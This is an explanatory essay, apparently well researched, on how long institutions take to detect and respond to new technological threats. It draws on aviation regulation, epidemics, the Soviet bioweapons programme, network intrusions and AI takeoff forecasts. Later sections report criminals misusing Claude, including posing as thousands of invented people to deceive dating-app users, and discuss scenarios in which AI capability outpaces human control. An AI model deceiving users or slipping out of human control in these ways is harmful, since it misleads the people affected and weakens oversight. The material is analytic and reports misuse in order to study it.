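# How long the world takes to respond to a new technological threat

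## What a response time is and how it is added up

The response time to a technological threat is the time from its emergence date, the day it first becomes able to do serious harm, to an effective response. The threat may be a weapon, a pathogen, a chemical or a piece of software. Response time is counted from the emergence date even if no one knows about the threat yet. A response is effective once measures in force stop the harm from growing or keep it below a stated level.

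Societies deal with most new dangers by seeing the harm, arguing about it and then building a defence. This works only if the response time is shorter than the response window, which is the time available before the harm becomes irreversible or too large to contain. A town that takes ten days to evacuate, for example, cannot rely on evacuation if the nearby volcano gives only a week's warning.

Artificial intelligence has made the comparison more urgent. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (March 2025) argues that AI able to speed up research would bring a series of hard problems "on a timescale far shorter than what human institutions are designed for". Forecasts of AI can inform estimates of the window's length, while past responses to weapons, diseases and pollutants provide a long record of how fast institutions act.

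### The five stages

The response time has five stages. The detection lag runs from the emergence date until someone able to raise the alarm notices the threat; epidemiologists have measured it for many disease outbreaks. The acceptance lag runs from the first credible evidence until those with power to act agree that the danger is real. The decision lag runs from that agreement to a binding decision, such as an order, a budget or a statute, and for laws on AI it has taken years. Development time is the time needed to produce a working countermeasure, which can be any device, drug, software fix, rule or practice that reduces the harm. Deployment time runs from then until the countermeasure protects enough people or systems.

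Several of these stages end in an announcement, a law or a prototype, none of which is yet an effective response. A vaccine that has passed its trials protects nobody until people receive it, and a software fix does nothing for a computer until someone installs it. The "stated level" in the definition also matters, because someone who sets the level afterwards can pick almost any date as the day the world got the problem under control.

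The stages need not come in this order. Sometimes a countermeasure already exists when the threat appears, and then the development time is zero. A government may also act as a precaution, before anyone has shown that the danger is real. In every case, the response window runs from the threat's emergence date. If the window is twelve months and nobody notices the threat for the first five, the people who raise the alarm have seven months left. They will seldom know this, because investigators usually work out the emergence date later, if at all.

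### Where the count begins and ends

American aviation shows how much a response time depends on the dates one picks. Orville and Wilbur Wright first flew a powered aeroplane in December 1903. President Calvin Coolidge signed the Air Commerce Act, which created the first federal regulator for civil flying, 22 years and five months later, on 20 May 1926. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) records that industry leaders had urged him to sign it because they believed the aeroplane could not reach its commercial potential without federal action.

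But the 1903 airplane endangered hardly anyone except its pilot. The threat emerged later, perhaps during the exhibition flying before the First World War or in the 1920s, when touring pilots sold rides to the public. Someone interested in the politics might start counting in 1919, when, according to the chronology *FAA History*, President Woodrow Wilson proposed that the Commerce Department license pilots and inspect aircraft, and Congress took no action. That start date gives a response time of about seven years.

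The end date of a response also depends on which step is counted. The Act gave the Commerce Department powers, but the department then had to write the rules. It published them in December 1926 as the Air Commerce Regulations, a 45-page document according to General Aviation News (2011). That month an official inspected an American aircraft for airworthiness for the first time. The new Aeronautics Branch certified its first aircraft design, a biplane called the Buhl Airster, on 29 March 1927, according to the FAA. Owners, pilots and mechanics who applied for their papers by the deadline could carry on as before until 1 July 1927, according to the FAA's *The First Federal Regulator for Aviation*.

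| Count from | To the signing of the Act (May 1926) | To the end of the grace period (July 1927) |
|---|---|---|
| First powered flight, December 1903 | 22 years 5 months | 23 years 6 months |
| Wilson's proposal, 1919 | about 7 years | about 8 years |
| Signing of the Act, May 1926 | – | 13 months |

Even July 1927 is early if we measure the response by how much of the industry the rules had reached. By the end of June 1927 the government had certified nine aircraft designs. The total was 47 a year later, 170 in mid-1929 and 287 in January 1930, according to the FAA's *William P MacCracken Jr*, a biography of the official who received the first federal pilot licence. Certificates are only a proxy, and the strict test would be a fall in crashes per mile flown.

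These figures are all correct, but they measure different things. Americans flew for 22 years without federal rules, and Washington took thirteen months to give a signed law practical effect. Britain, faced with the same technology, passed an Aerial Navigation Act in 1911 and a fuller Air Navigation Act in December 1920. The novelty of flight therefore cannot explain the whole American delay. A good part of it must come from American politics, which a single total would not show.

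### Collingridge's dilemma and the pacing problem

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, gave the best-known general account of why control comes late. *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) argues that people could change a technology cheaply early in its life, but they do not yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, industries and habits have grown up around it, and change has become slow and costly. Edge's *What Is Your Favorite Deep, Elegant, or Beautiful Explanation?* (2012) quotes his short version, "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen". Writers on technology now call this Collingridge's dilemma, or the dilemma of control.

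Ignorance lengthens the detection and acceptance stages, and entrenchment lengthens the decision and deployment stages. Each year that a harm goes unnoticed, owners, workers and customers come to depend more on its source, so delays in the early stages tend to lengthen the later ones. Treating the stages as separate delays with fixed lengths misses this effect.

Collingridge thought the trap could be escaped. Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (2018), complain that scholars constantly cite the dilemma but engage little with the rest of his work, much of which is about ways out. He wanted societies to favour technologies whose mistakes they can correct cheaply, which he called corrigibility. He also advised keeping several technical options open and making systems less sensitive to error. For example, a system of many small units is easier to change than one with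 a few very large plants and specialised infrastructure. Once someone has noticed a harm, these measures shorten the later stages or lengthen the response window, but they don't help anyone notice it sooner.

*Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the *UCLA Law Review*, restates the dilemma as a tension between knowledge and control and checks it against about forty years of environmental and safety regulation. Taken literally, the dilemma makes control impossible, and the article finds that history clearly refutes this. New technologies often do harm in familiar ways. A new engine may emit the same gases as older ones, for example, so regulators already know what to measure and which rules work. Regulation still lags in such cases. Millions of polluting cars were on the road before anyone began to clean them up, but control did catch up.

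The same article counts civil aviation and nuclear power among the successes, for a different reason. Their worst accidents are rare and hard to analyse in advance, but a fairly small number of competent organisations run the equipment, and engineers can build in several layers of protection. The article also lists what has been managed badly: harms that work through a newly discovered mechanism, harms that depend heavily on how people react to the technology, and capabilities that are diffuse, expansive and hard to define. It counts lagging and then recovering as a success only if there is no sudden collapse or irreversible change in the meantime, so the response window has to be long.

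Lawyers and policy writers discuss a related claim called the pacing problem: technology changes faster than the laws and institutions meant to govern it. Michael Huerta, then head of the FAA, said in a 2016 speech on drones that innovation moves at the speed of imagination and government at "the speed of government". Adam Thierer, a critic of heavy regulation, argued for the claim in The Bridge (2018), using the business writer Larry Downes's "law of disruption", which holds that technology changes exponentially while social, economic and legal systems change incrementally. Thierer gives three causes: cheap computing lets inventors quickly combine existing parts into new products; the public comes to expect those products and resists losing them; and American government has accumulated so many layers of rules that it adapts badly.

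Thierer has better evidence that technology moves fast than that law moves slowly. For technology he cites a measurement, the fall in the cost of sequencing a human genome from over $100 million to under $1,000 in two decades, but for law he has only quotations and cases. One case even suggests that delay can be harmless, since in Thierer's telling the US government's attempt to break up Microsoft dragged on so long that rival web browsers emerged without its help. Thierer grants that many enthusiasts for innovation would, for such reasons, call the lag a pacing benefit. He thinks their intuition is generally sound but still wants some oversight where harms could be large. The disagreement depends on what happens during the lag, since delay does little harm if markets solve the problem by themselves and great harm if the problem doubles every month. Even before a legislature passes a new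 statute, the general rules on negligence, fraud and dangerous products apply to new inventions.

### Takeoff speeds and an early list of lags

The philosopher Nick Bostrom applied the comparison to machines in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. He uses "takeoff" for the transition from AI that matches human ability to AI that far exceeds it in nearly every field. He sorts takeoffs by how long they last and hence how much chance people have to respond. A slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries and leaves time to adapt. A moderate one lasts months or years, so people can respond but cannot be confident that their response will be enough. A fast takeoff lasts minutes, hours or days, so it would be over within the detection lag. "Nobody need even notice anything unusual before the game is already lost", Bostrom writes, and the outcome then depends on preparations already in place.

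Bostrom thought a fast or moderate takeoff was more likely than a slow one. *Superintelligence 6* (Grace 2014), a reading group guide to his book, sets out his reasoning as an equation in which the rate of improvement equals the effort applied divided by the difficulty of further improvement. Bostrom expected effort to jump once machines reached human level, first because funding would increase and then because the machines would do the research themselves. He expected the difficulty to stay level or fall. Grace doubted that more effort reliably brings faster progress. She looked at renewable energy, where public funding rose steeply around 1980, and found surprisingly little relationship between funding and measures of progress, some of which improved at an almost steady rate. However, this is only one technology, chosen for convenience, and people did all the research.

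Brundage (2015), in *Taking superintelligence seriously*, collected other doubts. The economist Robin Hanson argued that intelligence is a bundle of many separate skills, so no single project could improve it vastly faster than the rest of the world. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio thought that research might run into a wall of growing complexity. The dispute is still open. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a study for the research organisation RAND, list it among the main sources of disagreement between forecasters, and ask whether improvement beyond human level will be "observable in time to respond". They point out that the answer depends on where one looks, because capability could climb quickly inside a laboratory while the economy outside changes slowly. Outsiders would then see little until the laboratory released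 its systems. If a takeoff lasted two years and became visible only after eighteen months, they would have six months left to respond.

Bostrom's classes describe the threat's side of the comparison. In June 2013 the independent writer Gwern Branwen had tried to estimate the response side, in notes later posted online as *Regulatory lags for New Technology*. Branwen distinguished regulatory delay, the time officials take to permit something that already works, from regulatory lag, the time between a technology becoming feasible and the first rules made in reaction to it. Branwen found few studies that measured the lag, so he roughly estimated it at about 30 years for computer hacking, more than five for high-frequency trading (in which computers buy and sell shares within fractions of a second), and more than six for self-driving cars.

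These numbers depend on the choice of dates, as the aviation figures do. Hobbyists learned to cheat the American telephone network with tone-making "blue boxes" in the mid-1960s. Congress passed the main statutes on computer crime in the mid-1980s, and serious enforcement began with a Secret Service operation in 1990. The response therefore took about 20 years if measured to the statutes and about 25 if measured to serious enforcement. A figure of 30 years requires counting to the mid-1990s, when penalties were still light. The range is even wider for high-frequency trading, which became possible in 1998 and grew dramatically from 2005. American share prices plunged in the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, and on 10 June the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) published new rules for halting trades. The response time is twelve years if counted from 1998, five years if counted from 2005,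 and five weeks if counted from the crash. It is also doubtful that the rules were an effective response to high-frequency trading as a whole, because they began as a six-month trial covering only part of the market.

Branwen concluded that if political systems react on the scale of election cycles, an AI takeoff could last half a decade or more without meaningful political control, and it "would effectively be a 'fast takeoff'". This improves on classifying takeoffs by calendar time, because it measures speed against the response time. But the three cases are weak evidence for the number, because they all concern profitable or minor activities, and none was an emergency of the kind that makes a government act within weeks.

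### Adding up the stages

When the stages of a response happen one after another, the response time is the sum of their lengths. If detection takes one month, acceptance two, decision three, development six and deployment four, the response takes 16 months. When stages run in parallel, only the longest adds to the total. Suppose laboratories start development as soon as someone notices the threat, while officials are still arguing. Acceptance and decision together take five months, which is less than the six months of development, so the whole response takes 1 + 6 + 4 = 11 months.

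Overlapping the stages saves time, but someone must pay for work on a danger that may turn out to be nothing. The overlap also changes which delays are worth shortening. Cutting the decision from three months to one saves two months in the sequential plan but nothing in the overlapping plan, because the laboratory would still be at work.

How much a faster response helps depends on how fast the harm grows. If the harm doubles every *d* days, after *T* days it is 2^(*T*/*d*) times its original size. With a doubling time of 30 days, the harm grows to 64 times its original size in 180 days, but only 16 times in 120 days. Shortening the response time from 180 to 120 days, a cut of one third, therefore reduces the harm to be dealt with by three quarters.

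The formula can also be reversed to find the response window. If a defence can cope with at most *K* times the original harm, it must be in place within *d* × log₂ *K* days. A defence able to handle a hundredfold increase has 199 days when the harm doubles every 30 days, and 66 when it doubles every ten. Doubling the capacity of the defence adds one doubling time to the window, while stretching the doubling time from 10 days to 20 doubles the whole window. Measures that slow the growth, even crudely, can therefore help more than a larger defence later.

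The formula is a guide to the early phase of anything that copies itself or spreads by contact. An epidemic, for example, slows once it runs short of people to infect. Other threats grow differently. A new bomb does harm only when it is used, and a pollutant may build up at a constant rate. The formula also gives only the size of the harm on the day the response takes effect, and leaves out the damage done before then.

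In practice, planners can only estimate how long each stage will take, and each estimate has some chance of being met. If five independent stages each have an 80% chance of being on time, the chance that all five are on time is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. To raise that to 90%, each stage would need about a 98% chance. The total may still come in on time when one stage is late, because another stage may finish early. Real stages are also rarely independent. A government that is quick to accept a danger may also be quick to legislate, and if all five stages always succeeded or failed together, the chance that all were on time would be 80%. But dependence also means that a delay in one stage makes delays in the others more likely.

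Delays are also lopsided, because a stage that usually takes two months can finish at most two months early but can run over by a year. Statisticians often describe such durations with a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the duration follows a bell curve. If stages have a median duration of two months and the natural logarithm of the duration has a standard deviation of 1, about one stage in six takes more than 5.4 months, and one in 44 takes more than 14.8.

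The five medians sum to ten months, but the mean of each stage is 2 × e^0.5, or about 3.3 months, because rare long delays pull it up. Means add whether or not the stages are independent, so the mean total is about 16.5 months. If the stages are independent, the total is ten months or less only about a quarter of the time. So a planner who adds up five typical durations sets a date that the response will probably miss, even without the optimism that psychologists call the planning fallacy. The size of the error depends on how much the delays vary. With a standard deviation of 0.5 instead of 1, the mean total is only 11.3 months.

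### Unfinished cases

Putting real numbers into this arithmetic requires a record of past responses, but that record is incomplete because some threats still have no effective response. For these threats, we know only that the response time is at least as long as the time that has passed so far. Statisticians call such cases right-censored.

Leaving out unfinished responses makes the past look faster than it was, because slow responses are the most likely to be unfinished. Suppose five threats emerge in the same year, and the world will respond to them after 2, 3, 4, 20 and 30 years. An observer who looks after ten years finds three finished cases, with an average of three years, while the true average for all five is 11.8 years. Counting the two unfinished cases as ten years each raises the observer's average only to 5.8 years, about half the true figure.

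The standard remedy comes from medical research, where some patients are still alive when a study ends. It counts each open case for as long as it has lasted. In the example, four of the five threats were still unanswered after two years, three of those four after three years, and two of those three after four years. Multiplying the fractions gives two fifths, so 40% of the threats had no response at the ten-year mark. The observer can also correctly report a median response time of four years, but can't calculate the average until the last cases finish.

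Two of the three entries in Branwen's list, high-frequency trading and self-driving cars, have a "more than" sign. Hacking, the only entry without one, is also the oldest. A technology that appeared in 2005 could not have shown a 30-year lag by 2013, however slow the response. A list of finished cases can include recent threats only if the response was quick, which can make it falsely appear that institutions have sped up.

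An equally important bias works in the opposite direction. People compile lists from cases they have heard of, and threats contained within weeks often leave little record. A list of famous disasters will therefore overstate how long the world usually takes to respond, even if its compilers handle unfinished cases correctly.

### When change comes faster than the response

A single threat involves one race between response time and response window. But AI and some other technologies keep changing, so a new version may arrive before anyone has dealt with the last. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, an October 2026 analysis by Sienicki and Sienicki, expresses this condition formally. It defines τ(change) as the typical interval between consequential changes to the systems in use, and τ(response) as the time needed to assess such a change and put an adequate response in place. Change outpaces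 response when τ(change) < τ(response).

When changes arrive faster than each can be dealt with, whether the backlog keeps growing depends on how the responses are organised. Suppose a consequential change arrives every six months and each takes 15 months to deal with. If several teams can work at once, the defence stays 15 months behind. If one institution must take the changes in turn, then in five years ten changes arrive and it finishes dealing with only four, so the backlog keeps growing.

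Sienicki and Sienicki caution that the inequality does not show that the gap between what AI systems can do and what people can control is widening, or that any safeguard has failed. Existing restrictions may already cover a change, and a developer can hold a system back until the response is ready. The size of the changes matters as well as their frequency. A widening gap may stay within a safe margin for some time, and a gap may already be too large even if it has stopped growing. Neither capability nor control has an agreed unit of measurement, so Sienicki and Sienicki use the gap to organise the inquiry and do not attach a figure to it.

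Before the flash crash of 6 May 2010, American exchanges had a rule for halting all trading in a collapse, and its lowest trigger was a 10% fall in the Dow Jones index. The index was down 9.16% at its worst that day, just short of the trigger, so trading continued while individual shares swung far more sharply. The SEC's rules that June addressed this gap by adding a five-minute halt for any covered share whose price moved by 10% within five minutes.

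## How long new threats go unnoticed

Noticing a new threat takes four things. The threat has to produce a signal, such as a cluster of sick people or an odd entry in a computer log. Someone has to be looking where the signal appears, be able to tell it from the ordinary events it resembles, and have a reason to report it. If any of the four is missing, the detection lag keeps growing.

Real threats are hard to tell from false alarms mainly because they are rare. Suppose a health agency hears of 1,000 clusters of illness a year, and one of them comes from a new pathogen. If its screening flags 99% of new pathogens and wrongly flags 5% of ordinary clusters, the agency will get about 50 false alarms for each real one.

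The agency can wait for more cases before it acts, but this lengthens the lag. An outbreak that starts with one case and doubles every five days takes about 33 days to reach 100 cases (5 × log₂ 100). Lowering the threshold for acting from 100 cases to 50 saves only five days. A laboratory test that detects the pathogen in a single patient could save most of the 33 days.

### Disease outbreaks

Detection lags are easiest to study in epidemics, because patients and doctors leave dated records. In *Global Capacity for Emerging Infectious Disease Detection, 1996–2014*, Kluberg, Mekaru and colleagues (2016) studied 347 outbreaks listed in the World Health Organization (WHO) Disease Outbreak News. They dated the start of each outbreak to the first known symptoms or medical visit, then looked for the earliest record of anyone recognising the outbreak.

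The median outbreak took 20 days to discover. The median time from the start of an outbreak was 32 days to the first public report, 36 days to laboratory confirmation and 49 days to verification by WHO. Time to discovery varied widely by region, with a median of 27 days in Africa and five in the Western Pacific.

These figures cover natural outbreaks that grew serious enough for WHO to publish reports on them. Kluberg and colleagues left out single cases, seasonal and endemic diseases, foodborne outbreaks, laboratory accidents and deliberate attacks. The figures also miss any outbreak that died out before anyone recognised it.

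The delay in discovering outbreaks fell by about 5.5% a year on average, which would cut it by nearly two thirds over 18 years, although progress slowed after 2010. Until 2007, an average of 2.5 outbreaks a year went undiscovered for more than 102 days, and after 2007 none did.

Kluberg and colleagues found that discovery delays were much shorter after June 2007, when the revised International Health Regulations began requiring governments to strengthen their disease surveillance. But when they split the data at other years, the contrast was greatest at 2005, two years before the rules took effect. They point to the spread of the internet and alarm over the 2003 SARS epidemic as other likely causes.

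Public reporting improved more slowly, by about 2.5% a year. Officials who find an outbreak may keep quiet because they fear for trade, tourism or their own jobs. Outbreaks in the least democratic quarter of the sample had a median of 10 days to discovery but 32.5 days to public communication. In the most democratic quarter, the medians were 17 and 23 days. These figures are consistent with closed governments finding outbreaks quickly and then delaying announcing them, but the margins of error are wide and the pattern is not steady across the two middle quarters.

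News outlets and other nongovernmental sources are sometimes the first to tell the public about an outbreak. In *Timeliness of Nongovernmental versus Governmental Global Outbreak Communications*, Mondor, Brownstein and colleagues (2012) compared how quickly these sources and governments reported outbreaks between 1996 and 2009. The median delay from the start of an outbreak to the first public report was 23 days when a nongovernmental source reported first and 33 days when a government did. The difference was not statistically significant, and it shrank to about 5% after they adjusted for region and period. Governments made about three fifths of the first reports.

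### The 7-1-7 target

In 2021 Tom Frieden, a former head of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), and colleagues proposed a target called 7-1-7. Health workers should detect every suspected outbreak within seven days of its emergence and notify the public health authorities within one day of detecting it. The authorities should then complete seven early actions within another seven days, including sending investigators, confirming the disease in a laboratory, starting infection control in hospitals and informing the public. Completing these actions only begins a response and falls well short of an effective one.

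*Implementation of the 7-1-7 target for detection, notification, and response* (Bochner, Makumbi and colleagues, 2023) applied the target to 41 past events in Brazil, Ethiopia, Liberia, Nigeria and Uganda. Health workers detected 54% of the events within seven days. Detection took a median of six days and ranged from 0 to 157. Health workers notified the authorities within one day of detection in 71% of events, and the authorities completed the early actions within seven days of notification in 49%. Only 27% of events met all three targets.

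If success on one target had no bearing on the others, about 19% of events would have met all three (0.54 × 0.71 × 0.49). The actual share was 27%, so delays tended to cluster in the same events. The kind of disease explains part of this. Six of the 11 outbreaks of viral haemorrhagic fevers, such as Lassa fever, met all three targets, while none of the 10 outbreaks of vaccine-preventable diseases did. But the gap between 19% and 27% amounts to only about three events, so some of it may be chance.

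Two larger studies allow the same check. Watakulsin, Jitpeera and colleagues (2026), in *Implementation of 7-1-7 for improving timeliness in outbreak detection and response*, assessed 1,435 events in Thailand between January 2024 and June 2025. Jetoh, Yeabah and colleagues (2026), in *Adoption and use of the 7-1-7 timeliness metrics*, assessed 134 events in Liberia over the same 18 months.

| | Five countries, 2018–22 | Thailand, 2024–25 | Liberia, 2024–25 |
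|---|---|---|---|
| Events assessed | 41 | 1,435 | 134 |
| Median time to detection | 6 days | 0 days | 6 days |
| Detected on time | 54% | 85% | 71% |
| Notified on time | 71% | 73% | 98% |
| Early actions on time | 49% | 83% | 59% |
| Met all three targets | 27% | 50% | 43% |
| Expected if the targets were independent | 19% | 52% | 41% |

In Thailand and Liberia, the actual share is almost exactly what it would be if the speed of detection and the speed of response were independent, so fast detection did not make a fast response more likely. In Thailand, recognising a rare disease was harder than responding quickly once it was identified. Health workers detected on time only 71% of outbreaks of "dangerous communicable diseases", a legal category that includes plague and Ebola, but the authorities completed the early actions on time in 99% of them.

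The table doesn't show that the world has become faster since 2022, because the studies chose their events differently. In the five-country study, governments picked events that represented their main risks and had usable records. Thailand counted every event that met its national criteria for a health threat, many of them presumably small and familiar. Liberia assessed nearly all its recorded events, but 61% of them were mpox, which its health workers were already watching for.

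The six-day medians also can't be compared with the 20 days Kluberg and colleagues found. For an endemic disease, the 7-1-7 clock starts when cases rise a set amount above their usual level, which may be long after the first patient fell ill.

When Bochner and colleagues asked officials what had delayed detection, they most often said that health workers did not know the disease or did not suspect it. This accounted for 12 of the 41 obstacles to detection, compared with four for slow laboratory confirmation. Diseases carried by insects and other vectors took longest to detect, with a median of 38 days.

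### Influenza in 2009

Averages explain little about how people can observe a pandemic without recognizing it. The best-documented case is the H1N1 influenza of 2009, which *Did Advances in Global Surveillance and Notification Systems Make a Difference* (Zhang, Lopez-Gatell and colleagues, 2013) reconstructs almost day by day. Two of the paper's four authors had led the Mexican side of the investigation, so they had inside knowledge but also a stake in the conclusions.

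The earliest confirmed patient fell ill in central Mexico on 24 February. In March a respiratory disease spread through La Gloria, a village in Veracruz state, and Mexico City had more flu-like illness than usual. None of this was remarkable at the end of a flu season. Many of the patients tested had ordinary influenza B, and Mexican laboratories had no test for a virus that nobody had yet described.

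A US Navy laboratory in San Diego found the virus by luck, while collecting patient samples for a trial of an experimental diagnostic device. On 1 April, it found that a child's sample contained an influenza virus it could not classify. The sample went through two laboratories in Wisconsin before the CDC identified a new H1N1 virus of swine origin on 14 April, 49 days after the first confirmed case.

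By then Mexico had reported the La Gloria outbreak to WHO's regional office as a potential international emergency. Mexican, American and Canadian officials held a conference call on 16 April, but the Americans did not mention the new virus. Mexico and the United States each had information the other needed to explain its own cases. Laboratories in Canada and the United States did not find the virus in Mexican samples until 23 April, after the CDC had published an alert. WHO declared an international emergency two days later.

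Several monitoring services had picked up the news from La Gloria in the first ten days of April. One was Veratect, a private company. In May, the *Washington Post* quoted its medical director as having said, "I suspect this is probably a false alarm." That December, he said he had been more worried than at any time in years of surveillance work. People tend to remember warnings as stronger than they were once they know the outcome, so accounts of ignored alarms need checking against what people wrote at the time.

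Zhang and colleagues estimated that a global alert might have gone out around 18 April, a week earlier than it did, if the laboratories had treated the Californian samples as urgent and told Mexico the results at once. This would have cut the detection lag from seven weeks to six, but they concluded that it would probably not have contained the virus, which had already spread through Mexico and the United States with the help of Easter travel. By 6 May WHO had counted 1,893 confirmed cases in 23 countries. An earlier alert could still have given vaccine makers an extra week.

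### COVID-19

The earliest known COVID-19 patients fell ill in Wuhan, China, in the first half of December 2019. A joint investigation by WHO and China dated the first known case to 8 December. The evolutionary biologist Michael Worobey later argued in the journal *Science* that this patient fell ill about a week later, and that the earliest known patient was a seafood seller whose symptoms began on 11 December.

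On 27 December 2019 Zhang Jixian, a doctor at a Wuhan hospital, reported a cluster of unusual pneumonia cases. The city's health commission announced 27 cases on 31 December, and WHO's monitoring staff picked up the news that day. On 3 January the national health authorities told laboratories not to publish findings on the virus without permission. A team led by the virologist Zhang Yongzhen in Shanghai had the complete genome by 5 January and released it anyway on 11 January.

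Doctors raised the alarm 16 days after 11 December, the public heard after 20 days, and the genome was published after 31. This was fairly quick compared with the 347 outbreaks, which had medians of 20 days to discovery and 32 to public communication. Zhang Jixian had an advantage over the Mexican doctors of 2009, because her patients' lung scans looked unusual and several of the patients came from one family.

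The true lag was longer, because the first known patient was probably not the first person infected. Geneticists have used the differences between early virus samples to estimate that the first human infection occurred around mid-to-late November, give or take several weeks. If it was 18 November, the virus had been spreading for 39 days when Zhang Jixian made her report. An ordinary detection lag had let the virus take hold in a city of 11 million people before she raised the alarm.

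### The Soviet biological weapons programme

Most epidemics are eventually detected because patients seek help. A secret weapons programme may produce no victims for years, and the people who know about it are ordered to say nothing. In 1972 the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans such weapons. Within about two years, Soviet leaders had set up Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organisation that developed pathogens for military use.

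Even inside Biopreparat, most of the thousands of researchers believed they were doing basic or defensive science. Ken Alibek, a deputy director who defected to the United States in 1992, described colleagues who learned the truth only when promoted into an inner circle. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a threat report by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude AI models, mentions the programme as a precedent for research whose purpose is hidden from its own staff.

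An accident revealed signs of the programme once, in April 1979, when anthrax spores escaped from a military site in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The United States asked Moscow for an explanation in March 1980, and Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. People can catch anthrax from meat, and some Western scientists, including the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson, found the explanation plausible. Satellite photographs could not settle the question, because a factory that grows bacteria for weapons looks much like one that grows them for vaccines.

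Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain in October 1989 and confirmed the Soviet biological weapons programme, which he described as far larger than Western intelligence agencies had supposed. President Boris Yeltsin of Russia acknowledged the programme in 1992. Matthew Meselson then took a team to Sverdlovsk and mapped where the anthrax victims had been on the day of the leak. Most had been in a narrow strip downwind of the military site, which ruled out contaminated meat as the cause.

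The first inside account came 17 years after the ban was signed, and the official admission came after 20. American officials, who were able to raise the alarm, suspected a violation by 1980 at the latest, so the detection lag was at most about eight years of that time. For most of the remaining years, they could not prove their suspicion and did not know the size of the programme.

### Intruders in computer networks

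Computer security firms use "dwell time" to mean the number of days an intruder spends in a network before anyone notices. Google's Mandiant, which investigates break-ins for clients, publishes the figures every year. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) reports a median of 14 days for the cases Mandiant investigated in 2025, up from 11 the year before. The median was 122 days both for espionage and for North Koreans who had used false names to get hired as remote IT workers.

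Motive explains much of the difference. Criminals who encrypt a company's files for ransom must announce themselves to be paid, while spies lose access when someone notices them. Many spies also choose to hide in routers and similar equipment at the edge of a network, where standard security software does not run. Intruders using one such tool, a backdoor called BRICKSTORM, remained undetected for nearly 400 days. Organisations commonly keep their logs for 90 days, so by the time they found the backdoor, they had often deleted the records showing how and when it got in. Without those records, investigators cannot establish when the threat emerged.

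Mandiant's figures cover only intrusions that someone found and that led the victim to call in Mandiant. They leave out intruders who are still hidden, who are probably the stealthiest, so the true median is likely to be higher. In 52% of cases the victim found the first evidence itself, up from 43% in 2024. In the rest, the victim first heard of the break-in from someone else.

Fourteen days is far too slow for many kinds of theft, though it would be a respectable lag for an epidemic. Criminal groups that break into networks often hand their access to a second group, which does the damage. According to Kutscher, the median time for this handover fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025 because the first group now installs the second group's tools during the break-in. Anthropic describes a case in which criminals using Claude went from one developer's stolen credential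 to full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours.

### Misuse of AI models

Companies that run AI models can look for misuse in their own records, and since 2025 Anthropic has published some of what it finds. In one of the cases with clearer dates, an operation used Claude to write and rewrite political stories for about 70 fake news sites. Anthropic traced the operation to a French advertising agency that apparently took whichever political side its customers paid for. The network published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages, though few real people seem to have read them.

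The agency registered its websites within ten weeks in mid-2025, and most of its 250 or more fake commenting accounts on X date from that June and July. Anthropic writes that it detected signs of coordination on 11 September 2025, when the sites published nearly identical articles about Congo and Rwanda within three minutes of each other. That was six to 15 weeks after those accounts were created. The lag may have been longer, since the wording could mean that the articles appeared on 11 September and Anthropic noticed them later. The operation was one of a set that Anthropic shut down between December 2025 and August 2026, so it ended at least 11 weeks after the articles appeared.

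Misuse that resembles something already known can be caught at once. In October 2024, North Korean hackers created four Claude accounts using internet addresses that other companies had already linked to them. Automated checks banned two of the accounts immediately, and the hackers abandoned the others without sending any requests, according to Anthropic (2025). But Anthropic's investigators discovered only through an ad hoc search that a Chinese group had used Claude in a nine-month campaign against Vietnamese telecommunications companies and government databases.

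Outsiders supply some of the leads, as they do for epidemics. A tip from All Eyes on Wagner, a group that tracks Russian mercenaries, led Anthropic to a propaganda operation in the Central African Republic. A lead from WhatsApp prompted OpenAI to investigate a Cambodian fraud ring that used ChatGPT, according to OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026).

These cases can't yield a median like the one for outbreaks, because Anthropic selects the most notable and novel ones, gives start dates for only some of them, and sees only what happens on its own models. Misuse can also be impossible to recognize from any single exchange. In April 2026 Anthropic found a network of more than 20 dating apps on which Claude was playing thousands of invented people. Over two weeks these characters talked to at least 25,000 users, who believed they were talking to humans. The instructions to Claude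 read like those for an ordinary role-playing app, and investigators recognized the fraud only when they looked at the whole network.

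## From first evidence to an accepted danger

Once someone has noticed a threat, the people with the power to act must still agree that it is real. In 1849 the London physician John Snow published evidence that dirty water spreads cholera. Most experts blamed bad air, and the Royal College of Physicians rejected his theory as "untenable". In 1854 cholera killed about 500 people in one London parish in ten days. Snow found that almost all of the 83 people who had died by 5 September had drunk from the Broad Street pump. On 7 September he recommended removing the pump's handle, and the authorities did so the next day.

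The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings*, a collection of case histories published in 2001, retells the episode as an early example of precaution. The authorities acted while medical opinion was still against Snow. If he had been wrong, their action would have done little more than annoy some residents.

### Why agreement comes late

The diseases caused by asbestos take decades to appear. If a material makes people ill 30 years after exposure and its use grows by 5% a year, use will have more than quadrupled by the time the first people fall ill (1.05³⁰ ≈ 4.3). By then an industry depends on the material, and most of the people it will harm have no symptoms.

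It is also hard to separate a new cause of a disease from the existing ones. Suppose 1% of people get a certain cancer anyway, and exposure to a chemical raises the risk to 1.2%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference by the usual statistical standard, researchers must compare about 43,000 exposed people with as many unexposed ones. If exposure instead raises the risk to 10%, about 100 people in each group are enough. A small increase in a common disease can kill far more people than a large increase in a rare one but be much harder to prove.

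Experts may resist evidence that contradicts what they have long taught. The European Environment Agency's *More or less precaution?* blames delays on scientists who are too attached to conventional theories and demand very strong evidence before they accept that something causes harm, and on businesses that face an immediate cost if officials act. Some of these businesses have paid to spread doubt about the evidence. "Doubt is our product", an executive at the American tobacco company Brown & Williamson wrote in a 1969 memo.

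### The "Late lessons" collections

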